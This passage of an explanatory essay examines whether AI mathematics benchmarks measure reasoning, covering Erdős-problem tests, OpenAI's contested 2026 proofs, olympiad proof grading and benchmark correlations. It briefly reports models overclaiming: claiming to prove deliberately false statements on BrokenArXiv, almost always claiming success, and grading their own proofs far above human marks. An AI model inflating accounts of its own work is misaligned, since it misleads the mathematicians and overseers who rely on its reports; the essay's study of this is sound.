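The two groups also differed in how the model represented right and wrong answers. The researchers attached either the correct option or an incorrect one to each question and compared the model's internal states. The states for right and wrong answers were generally further apart on the knowledge benchmarks. But this could reflect how people write wrong options, which often name quite different things in a factual quiz but may differ by a single digit in a mathematics test.

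For reasons like these, Wang and colleagues describe their results only as associations. The prompt, the wording of the options and the choice of benchmarks could contribute to the patterns. To show that an internal state causes an answer, researchers have to intervene on it. In activation patching, for example, they copy the state of one layer from a run on one question into a run on another and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues did not do this, and outside researchers can't do it with the leading closed models because it requires access to the network.

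## Setting problems that nobody has solved

A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so open problems seem to be the clearest test of reasoning. They can also be used on closed models, because checking a proof doesn't require access to the model's training data or weights.

The test can still mislead, because the answer may already be in the literature, unnoticed, or the problem may be open only because few people have tried it.

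### Solutions that nobody had noticed

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems that the site listed as open, but the model had found solutions that were already published. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

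Finding a forgotten paper that solves a problem takes much less reasoning than solving the problem, though it is useful and it can take skill to see that the paper answers a question someone else worded differently. Whether a problem counts as open depends on what the person who lists it has read. Ana, who didn't know Fermat's little theorem, could honestly have listed the remainder when 2<sup>100</sup> is divided by 101 as an open problem.

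A more common difficulty is that the literature already contains most of a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Terence Tao's description of a spectrum that starts with the model reproducing a published solution and moves towards it recombining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies on this spectrum, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

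One way to reduce the risk is to use problems that mathematicians have just solved in their research but have not published. The First Proof project did this in February 2026 with ten problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help. In a second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and sent the proofs to expert referees, who judged novelty as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Such problems certainly have solutions, and someone knows how hard they are, but an unpublished proof may still consist entirely of published ideas.

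### Problems that few people have tried

Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that mathematicians specialise so narrowly that almost every problem gets too little attention. Perhaps ten people know what all the words in a particular problem mean, and none of them may have had time to work on it. For some constructions, he said, a model that improves on the best known result has "tried one thing rather than zero things", because that result comes from someone who ran a simple search on a laptop over a weekend.

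By then, AI had solved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124. Litt noted that the 1996 paper behind the problem had only 14 citations, many of them probably for other questions in the same paper. Bloom made a similar complaint about using his website as a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

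Lack of attention can't explain every unsolved problem, though. Litt pointed out that mathematicians very rarely find short proofs of well-known conjectures, as they would if easy open problems were common. His example of a problem that people have seriously attempted is finding a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23. He thought a large, well-funded effort would solve it, and said he would be very excited if an AI did.

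Success rates on new lists of open problems could fall even while models improve, because the easy problems get solved as more mathematicians try models on their favourite questions. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. A problem still open at the end of 2026 is more likely to be one that several models have already failed to solve.

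### Recording the difficulty in advance

Epoch AI launched the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems. The mathematicians who contribute problems rate them before they are solved, so that hindsight doesn't influence the ratings.

Contributors rate a problem's importance as moderately interesting, a solid result, a major advance or a breakthrough. The M23 problem counts as a major advance. They also estimate how many mathematicians have made serious attempts, from 2–4 to 50–100, and guess how long the best-suited mathematician would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving the problem. Those guesses range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, but Epoch AI reports that contributors thought the guesses might be no better than noise. The number of serious attempts is probably the most useful rating for spotting neglected problems, because it concerns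 something that has already happened.

A computer program checks each answer. For M23, the program can quickly check whether a polynomial has the right symmetries, although no known method can find such a polynomial. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which an ordinary program can't check, so the benchmark leaves them out.

At the benchmark's launch, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on it. They could generally solve variants with known solutions but showed little promise on the open problems, and sometimes stopped after identifying a problem as open. One of the benchmark's problems is a Ramsey-type problem, which asks how large a hypergraph (a collection of sets of points) can get before some pattern must appear in it. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve it, in March 2026.

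Epoch AI had written in advance that such a success would be less impressive if it relied mostly on an existing result that the contributors didn't know about, or if a company had used a supercomputer search in place of insight. It added that adapting known results in new ways would not make a success less impressive, because much of mathematical research does that.

Failures are harder to interpret because a problem may have no solution in the required form. The benchmark had grown to 50 problems by August, and Epoch AI estimated that 10 to 40 per cent of them were unsolvable in this sense. Solved problems also leave the benchmark, so it can show that some AI has reached a given level of difficulty, but it can't be used to compare models fairly.

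### Sixty-eight Erdős conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, is better suited to comparing models. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He admits the choice was personal.

A model scores only by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The problems can therefore include general statements as well as constructions. But a model may find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean, so scores may understate mathematical ability.

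The design of FrontierMath Erdős responds to Tao's complaints that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost and how much people helped. Every model gets one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models work without human help or internet access, but they can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

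A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. On its own, a difference of two successes to none could easily be chance. But Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, counting the official run and later attempts, so those successes were not flukes.

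Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. Computing for all attempts cost over $220,000 in total. These additional results don't count towards the official score, but they provide more information about the methods.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If no two subsets of *n* whole numbers have the same sum, how small can the largest number be? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | Linear algebra |
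| 74 | Can a graph be very close to two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | Elementary induction |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | Three different elementary arguments |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | Counting one quantity in two ways |
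| 571 | Which rates of growth can occur when a graph must avoid a fixed pattern? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | The hardest of the five, and not yet well understood |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about how small the largest of *n* positive whole numbers can be if all their subsets have different sums. The powers of 2 have this property, and for four numbers they give 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The best previous construction reached about 0.22 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra showed that the fraction can be arbitrarily small, which disproves the conjecture.

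Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, has a proof that Bloom found surprisingly short and elegant. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices. When *k* is 3, for example, the only tree is a path of two edges, and any graph with more than *n*/2 edges has two edges that meet.

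The proof has three main steps.

1. List all *n*! orderings of the vertices. In each ordering, count the edges at the first vertex, then add up these counts. Each end of an edge comes first in (*n* − 1)! orderings, so a graph with *m* edges gives a total of 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.
2. Show by induction that if some tree with *k* vertices is missing from the graph, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!.
3. Compare the two. If the tree is missing, 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, and so *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree.

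The argument counts a quantity in two ways, which is a very old technique, but nobody since 1962 seems to have found this particular quantity and the induction that bounds it. The argument doesn't depend on an obscure theorem, and many mathematicians had already worked on the problem, so the success is hard to explain by breadth of knowledge or by a lack of earlier attention.

The official score of 3 per cent is already a poor guide to what AI can do. It comes from one model run on a small budget, and OpenAI's October proofs settled many of the problems that Astra had not.

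### Ten results in August

OpenAI made a larger claim on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results from an internal version of Astra on problems in geometry, group theory, quantum computing and other fields, including solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 183. Bloom describes these two problems and the unit distance conjecture as famous in their fields, with many earlier papers and partial results. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, had tried to disprove the unit distance conjecture and failed.

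OpenAI released Lean proofs of all ten results. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. This is strong evidence that the proofs are valid, but people still have to check that the formal statements match the original problems, and Lean can't show whether the ideas are new.

Mathematicians who read the proofs soon found familiar ideas in them. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the result on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Miller accused OpenAI of presenting the argument as its own.

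Another result is that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler, finite groups can't approximate them in a certain way. The key step in the proof combines ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

A third result, about games played with quantum information, combined ideas from different fields. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version in 2016, said the proof started where his own had stopped. He thought it got further by using tricks that specialists in operator theory and functional analysis probably already knew between them, though he did not yet fully understand the proof when he wrote this.

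OpenAI originally announced that nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. It later changed the wording, and told Scientific American that it would make small updates to the paper and was meeting the usual standards for mathematicians. The dispute is partly about credit, but it also affects how impressive the results are. If two recent papers already contained the main ideas for a proof, the model had much less to discover than OpenAI originally implied.

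OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the ten solutions cost about $2,000. That figure excludes failed attempts, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had tried other major problems without success. The public therefore can't calculate a success rate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then reported that Claude Fable had solved five of the ten within a day, without internet access. He said its argument was essentially the same as the OpenAI model's for only one of the five. If Claude Fable did solve them, those five had stayed open partly because nobody had given them to a capable model in the right way.

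Alpöge had used Fable in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. *Brute intelligence* quotes Tao as saying the example "appears like a massive miracle". Anyone can check a counterexample by calculation, but the formula doesn't show whether a new idea or a long search produced it.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove that it can.

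The proof describes a vortex that shrinks towards a point and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid and that the result covers the Clay Institute's statements C and D. Those statements allow such a force, so the proof would settle the problem as the institute posed it. It would leave open whether a flow can break down without a force.

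International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. That is about 13 million per copy, or about as much text as a hundred novels. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. If the proof survives further scrutiny, it will be by far the most important one an AI has produced. When it was announced, the Clay Institute had not accepted it and independent mathematicians had not verified it.

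The circumstances also make it a less controlled test than FrontierMath Erdős. OpenAI said it started work after hearing rumours that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to be about different equations. Still, a solver can infer from a rumour of success that a problem is worth a great deal of effort. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that other rumours circulated about the origins of the proof, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

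To judge whether the proof introduced a new technique, specialists have to compare it with earlier work on fluids, which can take much longer than checking that the proof is correct. The same is true of each of the 700 or more proofs from October.

### Joining old ideas and inventing new ones

In his January interview, Litt said that models could apply well-known techniques reliably but had not developed a new one. He also predicted that AI would not autonomously solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems in the next ten years. Less than eight months later, OpenAI claimed to have solved one.

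His view of what models could achieve changed quickly, most of all his view of how far they could get by combining known techniques. In February, in a post quoted by Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he had misjudged even existing models. He still asked whether a model could produce a new technique, or an argument that wasn't "routine for the right expert", but he doubted that any part of mathematical research was inherently beyond them. By September he accepted that AI was solving major open questions, although the summary of Li and Litt still describes models as weak at building theories.

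In January, Litt described a continuum between old techniques and new ones. He said a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together. On that view, a model that combines ideas well enough is inventing, and invention requires no further ability.

A calculation supports the view that combining ideas takes deep reasoning. The 476,000 papers in the FrontierMath Erdős library form about 113 billion pairs. The whole Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion tokens, little more than one per pair. A system therefore can't try pairs at random. It has to judge which few results might work together and then adapt them, because a published argument rarely fits a new problem exactly.

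But a solver can narrow the choice of papers before it starts. If 200 papers are relevant to a problem, they form only 19,900 pairs, and a system could try every one. A model that knows all 200 papers might then succeed by working through the pairs, without a deep insight. This is the argument for calling such a success breadth at scale. Scientific American supports this view, attributing the result on sofic groups to superhuman patience in assembling puzzle pieces.

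The proofs support different answers. Yuen's account of the quantum result suggests that breadth contributed a lot, because few people know both fields well. Breadth explains less of the result on sofic groups. Specialists could read both of the earlier papers, and Thom had co-written one of them, yet in seven years nobody had published the combination. Perhaps nobody tried hard enough, or the step was hard to see. The short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is the best evidence that a model can find a step that many well-informed people had missed. But Astra found it in only one of three attempts, so making several attempts helped too.

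Researchers could test the breadth explanation here too by supplying the missing facts. For the result on sofic groups, they could give a model from before August 2026 the 2016 and 2019 papers, mixed with others from the same field. If the model then found the proof, the obstacle had probably been knowing or finding the papers. If it still failed, Astra must have contributed something more than the papers.

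Litt suggested a slower test of whether an idea is really new, which is to wait five years and count the results other people prove with it. The early signs for the unit distance solution are promising. By 1 August, ten weeks after its announcement, OpenAI had listed five papers that followed from it, including one by Bloom and three colleagues on another of Erdős's conjectures. However, OpenAI chose the papers, and a paper can build on a result without using the technique that proved it.

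## Checking whether a score predicts success on other tasks

Most benchmarks use questions that somebody has already answered. For these benchmarks, researchers can check whether a high score predicts success on other tasks. If a benchmark measures reasoning, a model that does well on it should also do well on tasks that need the same reasoning but different knowledge or a different kind of answer.

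In the earlier question about 2<sup>100</sup>, Ana, Ben and the solver who calculated the remainder directly all answered 1. Suppose the examiner then asks for a proof that *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*, for every prime *p* that does not divide *a*. Ana can reuse her argument with *a* in place of 2 and *p* in place of 101. Ben can answer if he remembers the proof as well as the theorem. The third solver has to start over, because a calculation for one prime doesn't prove the result for other primes.

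A model may fail a second task simply because it is harder than the first, so the failure doesn't by itself discredit the model's score on the first. Researchers can use people's results to estimate how well the model should do on the second task. Suppose almost anyone who could solve a quarter of a benchmark would also win a medal in a certain contest. If a model solves a quarter of the benchmark but does badly in the contest, it probably got its score in a different way from people.

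### A quarter of FrontierMath

In December 2024, a month after the FrontierMath benchmark launched, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. David Matolcsi, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), asked Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, what to make of this. Glazer expected o3 to easily win gold at the IMO, a contest in which school students have to write full proofs for six problems.

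The public couldn't use o3 yet, so Matolcsi tried o3-mini-high, a smaller model that had scored 32 per cent when OpenAI tested it with a programming tool. He gave it problems from KöMaL, a monthly competition for Hungarian school students. It solved roughly 40 per cent of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones. He judged it about as good as the best Hungarian student in eighth grade, and somewhat worse than he had been in ninth.

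In one of the five-point problems, a grasshopper jumps around on the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once. The question is whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive whole number exactly once. The model got this wrong every time, but five Hungarian students in eighth and ninth grade solved it. The answer is yes, because the grasshopper can keep repeating four jumps:

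1. Jump well past every number visited so far, with a longer jump than any before.
2. Make the shortest jump it has not yet used.
3. Jump far away again, with another record length.
4. Jump back to the smallest number it has not yet visited.

Starting from 1, it could land on 3, 4, 10 and then 2, using jumps of 2, 1, 6 and 8. No jump length repeats, and each round uses the shortest length not yet used and lands on the smallest number not yet reached.

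Matolcsi thought the discrepancy came mainly from FrontierMath's short answers. In his experience, the main idea in a short-answer school contest problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is in calculating correctly. He had helped choose problems for such contests and found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones. A model that knows many methods could therefore do well on short-answer problems and badly on proofs.

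The grasshopper problem does not fit this explanation very well. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath replied that the problem was easy and could be solved with a standard method, which he had explained in his own training material. Broad knowledge should have helped the model here too.

Glazer replied that OpenAI's high scores came from much longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. He had the reasoning traces, in which the model raised objections to its own reasoning, corrected many of its errors and backtracked until it expressed confidence in a solution. In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini-high had scored only 11 per cent. Matolcsi had therefore tested a weaker system than the one that got the high scores. He accepted that this mattered, but he still didn't know how well the stronger system could write proofs.

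### Proofs at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) soon ran a more careful test in *Proof or Bluff?*, giving models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have seen the solutions. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experienced judges marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum total of 42 points across the six problems.

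o3-mini, the model Matolcsi had tried, averaged 0.9 points. The released version of o3, which Glazer had expected to win gold easily at a harder contest, averaged 9.1 points, or 22 per cent of the maximum. The highest average was 12.6, by a version of DeepSeek-R1 that came out two months after the contest and may have been trained on the problems.

Problem 5 shows how much the form of the answer can matter. It asks for all positive whole numbers *k* such that

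(C(*n*, 0)<sup>*k*</sup> + C(*n*, 1)<sup>*k*</sup> + … + C(*n*, *n*)<sup>*k*</sup>) ÷ (*n* + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is again the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* is 2, the sum is 1 + 2<sup>*k*</sup> + 1, which is divisible by 3 only if *k* is even. Anyone who tries this one case can guess that the answer is the even numbers, and a benchmark that checked only answers would give the guess full marks. The hard part is to prove that every even *k* works for every *n*. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

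The judges saw many proofs that relied on patterns from small cases, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Petrov and colleagues blamed some odd habits on training that rewards a clearly marked final answer. On problem 5, for example, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave 2 as its final answer.

These habits support Matolcsi's explanation, since guessing from small cases often works when only the final answer is graded. But the models also made plain logical errors, and they often tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Asking for a short answer would have hidden these weaknesses.

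### The problem the gold medallists missed

At the next IMO, in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that OpenAI used an experimental model with a lot of extra computation, which let it think for longer and explore many lines of reasoning at once. We would expect this result if Glazer was right about thinking time, although the model was also newer.

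Both companies' models missed problem 6. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. Some arrangements need fewer tiles than the obvious one, which leaves the gaps along a diagonal. In the 4 by 4 version below, letters mark the tiles and dots mark the gaps.

```
Gaps on a diagonal      Gaps in a pinwheel
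6 tiles                 5 tiles

. A A A                 A . B B
B . C C                 A E E .
B D . E                 . E E C
B D F .                 D D . C
```

On the full grid, placing the gaps along the diagonal requires 4,048 tiles, while the best arrangement requires only 2,112. The models had proved the other five results, and this problem has a numerical answer, so neither proof-writing nor the answer format explains the failure very well. A solver has to notice that spreading the gaps out leaves room for large square tiles. Models also struggled that year with programming problems that depend on this kind of observation.

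Several AI systems reportedly got perfect scores on the 2026 contest. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports one by dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds a perfect score by Huawei's Celia and four more in a test by the investor Deedy Das. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks that year.

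| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 each | IMO organisers |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

The official grades are the best evidence, but they may not be quite comparable to students' grades. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a coordinator recalls AI companies' representatives walking around the 2025 closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Students' marks depend on confidential marking schemes and discussion among coordinators. For 2026, Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers and nobody had helped the model during the test.

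Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that many news reports treated Das's four results as equivalent to the official ones. Das's results are weaker evidence, because AI graders can be much too generous. In Petrov and colleagues' study, o3-mini gave its own USAMO proofs 19.5 points, while people gave them 0.9. Newer models grade better, but some are still too generous. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same marks as people on the 2026 USAMO, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9 per cent and people gave them 47.0 per cent.

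### Did the gap close?

The 2026 USAMO is better evidence than the IMO of whether short-answer scores now predict proof-writing, because the MathArena team tested many models on both short-answer problems and proofs, and people reviewed all the proof grades. The table also includes BrokenArXiv, whose makers take a claim from a new paper, make it false, and ask the model to prove it. A model passes if it says the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

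| Model | Short-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

OpenAI's models now do at least as well on proofs as on short answers. GPT-5.5 came out the month after the contest and might have seen the problems, but GPT-5.4 did nearly as well. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 4 points of GPT-5.4 on short answers but scored only half as much on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank models precisely, but a gap of 48 points is hard to explain by chance alone.

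The leading models soon learned to write olympiad proofs. Glazer's forecast was wrong about o3 but right about systems that appeared seven months after OpenAI's announcement. Even so, FrontierMath was a poor predictor of this ability, because readers couldn't tell from a score of 25 per cent whether a model could write proofs. Short-answer scores still had this weakness in spring 2026, when two models with similar scores could differ enormously at proofs.

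BrokenArXiv suggests that proof scores have a similar limit. GPT-5.4 scored almost perfectly on the USAMO, where every statement it had to prove was true, but it claimed to prove most of the false statements in BrokenArXiv. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues also noticed that models almost always claimed success, while human contestants usually know when they have failed. A mathematician whose conjecture might be false therefore can't rely on a model's olympiad score alone.

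### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how a set of well-known benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this agreement. It combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into one number per model, even though few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside marks for guessing, the expected score is roughly

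score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A computer finds the capability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best fit all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 145 and slope 0.2. A model with a capability of 145 should score 50 per cent on it, one at 150 should score 73 per cent, and one at 160 should score 95 per cent. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest capability, 166.

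The high correlations don't show that all these benchmarks measure reasoning, because they would look much the same if some measured only knowledge. Newer models tend both to know more and to reason better than older ones, just as older children tend to have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies than younger ones. A pure knowledge test and a pure reasoning test could therefore rank the models in exactly the same order. If a third benchmark also produced that order, researchers couldn't tell from the scores which of the two abilities it depended on.

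How well a benchmark score appears to predict success on other tasks depends heavily on the range of models compared. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. One of its measures includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and even a crude test could tell those two apart. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is more informative, particularly if one knows more and another reasons better. However, their scores on different benchmarks will agree less, and there will be fewer models to compare.

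### What Claude models are good at

One way to look for separate abilities is to remove the general trend and examine what is left. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* does this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were similar for science questions (0.30 for GPQA Diamond), mathematics (0.25 for FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3) and programming (0.23 for SWE-bench Verified).

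The next component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant. Models with high values on it were good at long computer tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models.

Later results support this. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses separate versions of the ECI for software engineering and mathematics, on the same scale as the general index. Most generations of Claude scored higher in software than their general score would predict, and lower in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. In September, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 a general score of 164 and a software score of 167. Astra had the opposite profile, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software.

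Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general trend. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve all of them. Claude's profile is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models equally good at mathematics, but Epoch AI admits that the evidence isn't strong. The evidence also doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning, since a model could be better at software because it knows more about it or has had more practice reasoning about it.

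Researchers disagree about how many abilities there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another 2023 study that found only one. The answer depends partly on which models and tests they include, so this kind of analysis can't settle what a particular benchmark measures.

### Should success through breadth count for less?

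Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued that language models do approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns an exact record, a language model produces something close to what it was trained on, so the wording can be new even if the model has not worked anything out. His example is the old interview question of why manhole covers are round. It may have tested reasoning when it was first asked, but now it mostly identifies candidates who have studied interview questions. If models get their scores in the same way, the scores reflect the training corpus more than what the models would do without it.

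Kambhampati formed this view before companies trained models to reason at length, and newer results make a strong version of it hard to defend. His group created Mystery Blocksworld to make retrieval less useful, but Gemini 3.1 Pro performed only slightly worse when researchers disguised planning tasks in a similar way. The short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is also hard to describe as retrieval, unless the word covers any use of known techniques, which would include most of what mathematicians do.

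Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, comes close to saying on the organisation's podcast that only results matter. He argues that a well-designed benchmark consists of tasks that people care about in their own right, so success is worth something even if it doesn't generalise very far. His example is FrontierMath: Open Problems, where each problem is one that some mathematician wants solved. A correct proof is just as useful to that mathematician even if the model found it by trying every technique in the literature.

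Burnham also recommends reading scores literally. A high score on GPQA means that a model can answer self-contained science questions like those in GPQA. People who expected such a model to do a scientist's job expected something the benchmark doesn't test. His colleague Tom Adamczewski thinks reading scores this way is harder than it sounds, because it is unclear which other tasks count as similar. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer such questions to have much larger effects on the economy than he saw when models were scoring about 50 per cent.

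So how a model succeeded can matter even to people who care only about results. Chollet's measure implies that a model that got its score by working out methods should do better on a problem with no published method than a model that got the same score by already knowing them. Breadth of knowledge should therefore count fully as evidence of how a model will do on familiar work, but less as evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar work. Of the three positions, this one fits the evidence best.

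How much less depends on how well training carries over to new tasks, which nobody has measured well. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports some signs that it does carry over. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that companies probably didn't train them on. They also rebuild software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But models showed little or no improvement after repeatedly playing a long strategy board game.

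Burnham suggests keeping two very different benchmarks secret, such as one of dull office work and one of video games, and watching whether scores on both rise at the same time. If both rose together, it would be a sign of general ability, but as with ARC-AGI-3, outsiders couldn't rule out that a company had trained its model on similar tasks.

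## A worked example that combines the tests

Each of these tests can give a result with more than one explanation. Researchers can still reach a verdict by combining tests, because the alternative explanations differ from test to test. For example, a model may score lower on rewritten items because they are harder than the originals, but that can't explain why it fails most often on the originals that experts rated as inventive.

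The example below uses a benchmark of 300 short-answer problems in mathematics and science. The benchmark, the model and all their figures are invented. Each problem has a rewritten twin with the same solution logic but new numbers, a new setting and a different answer. The model solves 240 originals (80 per cent) and 213 twins (71 per cent).

### Is the drop real?

| | Twin right | Twin wrong | Total |
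|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 204 | 36 | 240 |
| Original wrong | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 213 | 87 | 300 |

The model got the same result on both versions of 255 problems, so the drop comes entirely from the other 45. If rewriting made no difference, about half of those 45 should go each way. The actual split is 36 to 9. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, divides the square of the difference by the sum:

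(36 − 9)<sup>2</sup> ÷ (36 + 9) = 27<sup>2</sup> ÷ 45 = 16.2.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20. The probability that it produces a value of 16.2 or more is below one in 10,000, so the drop is almost certainly real.

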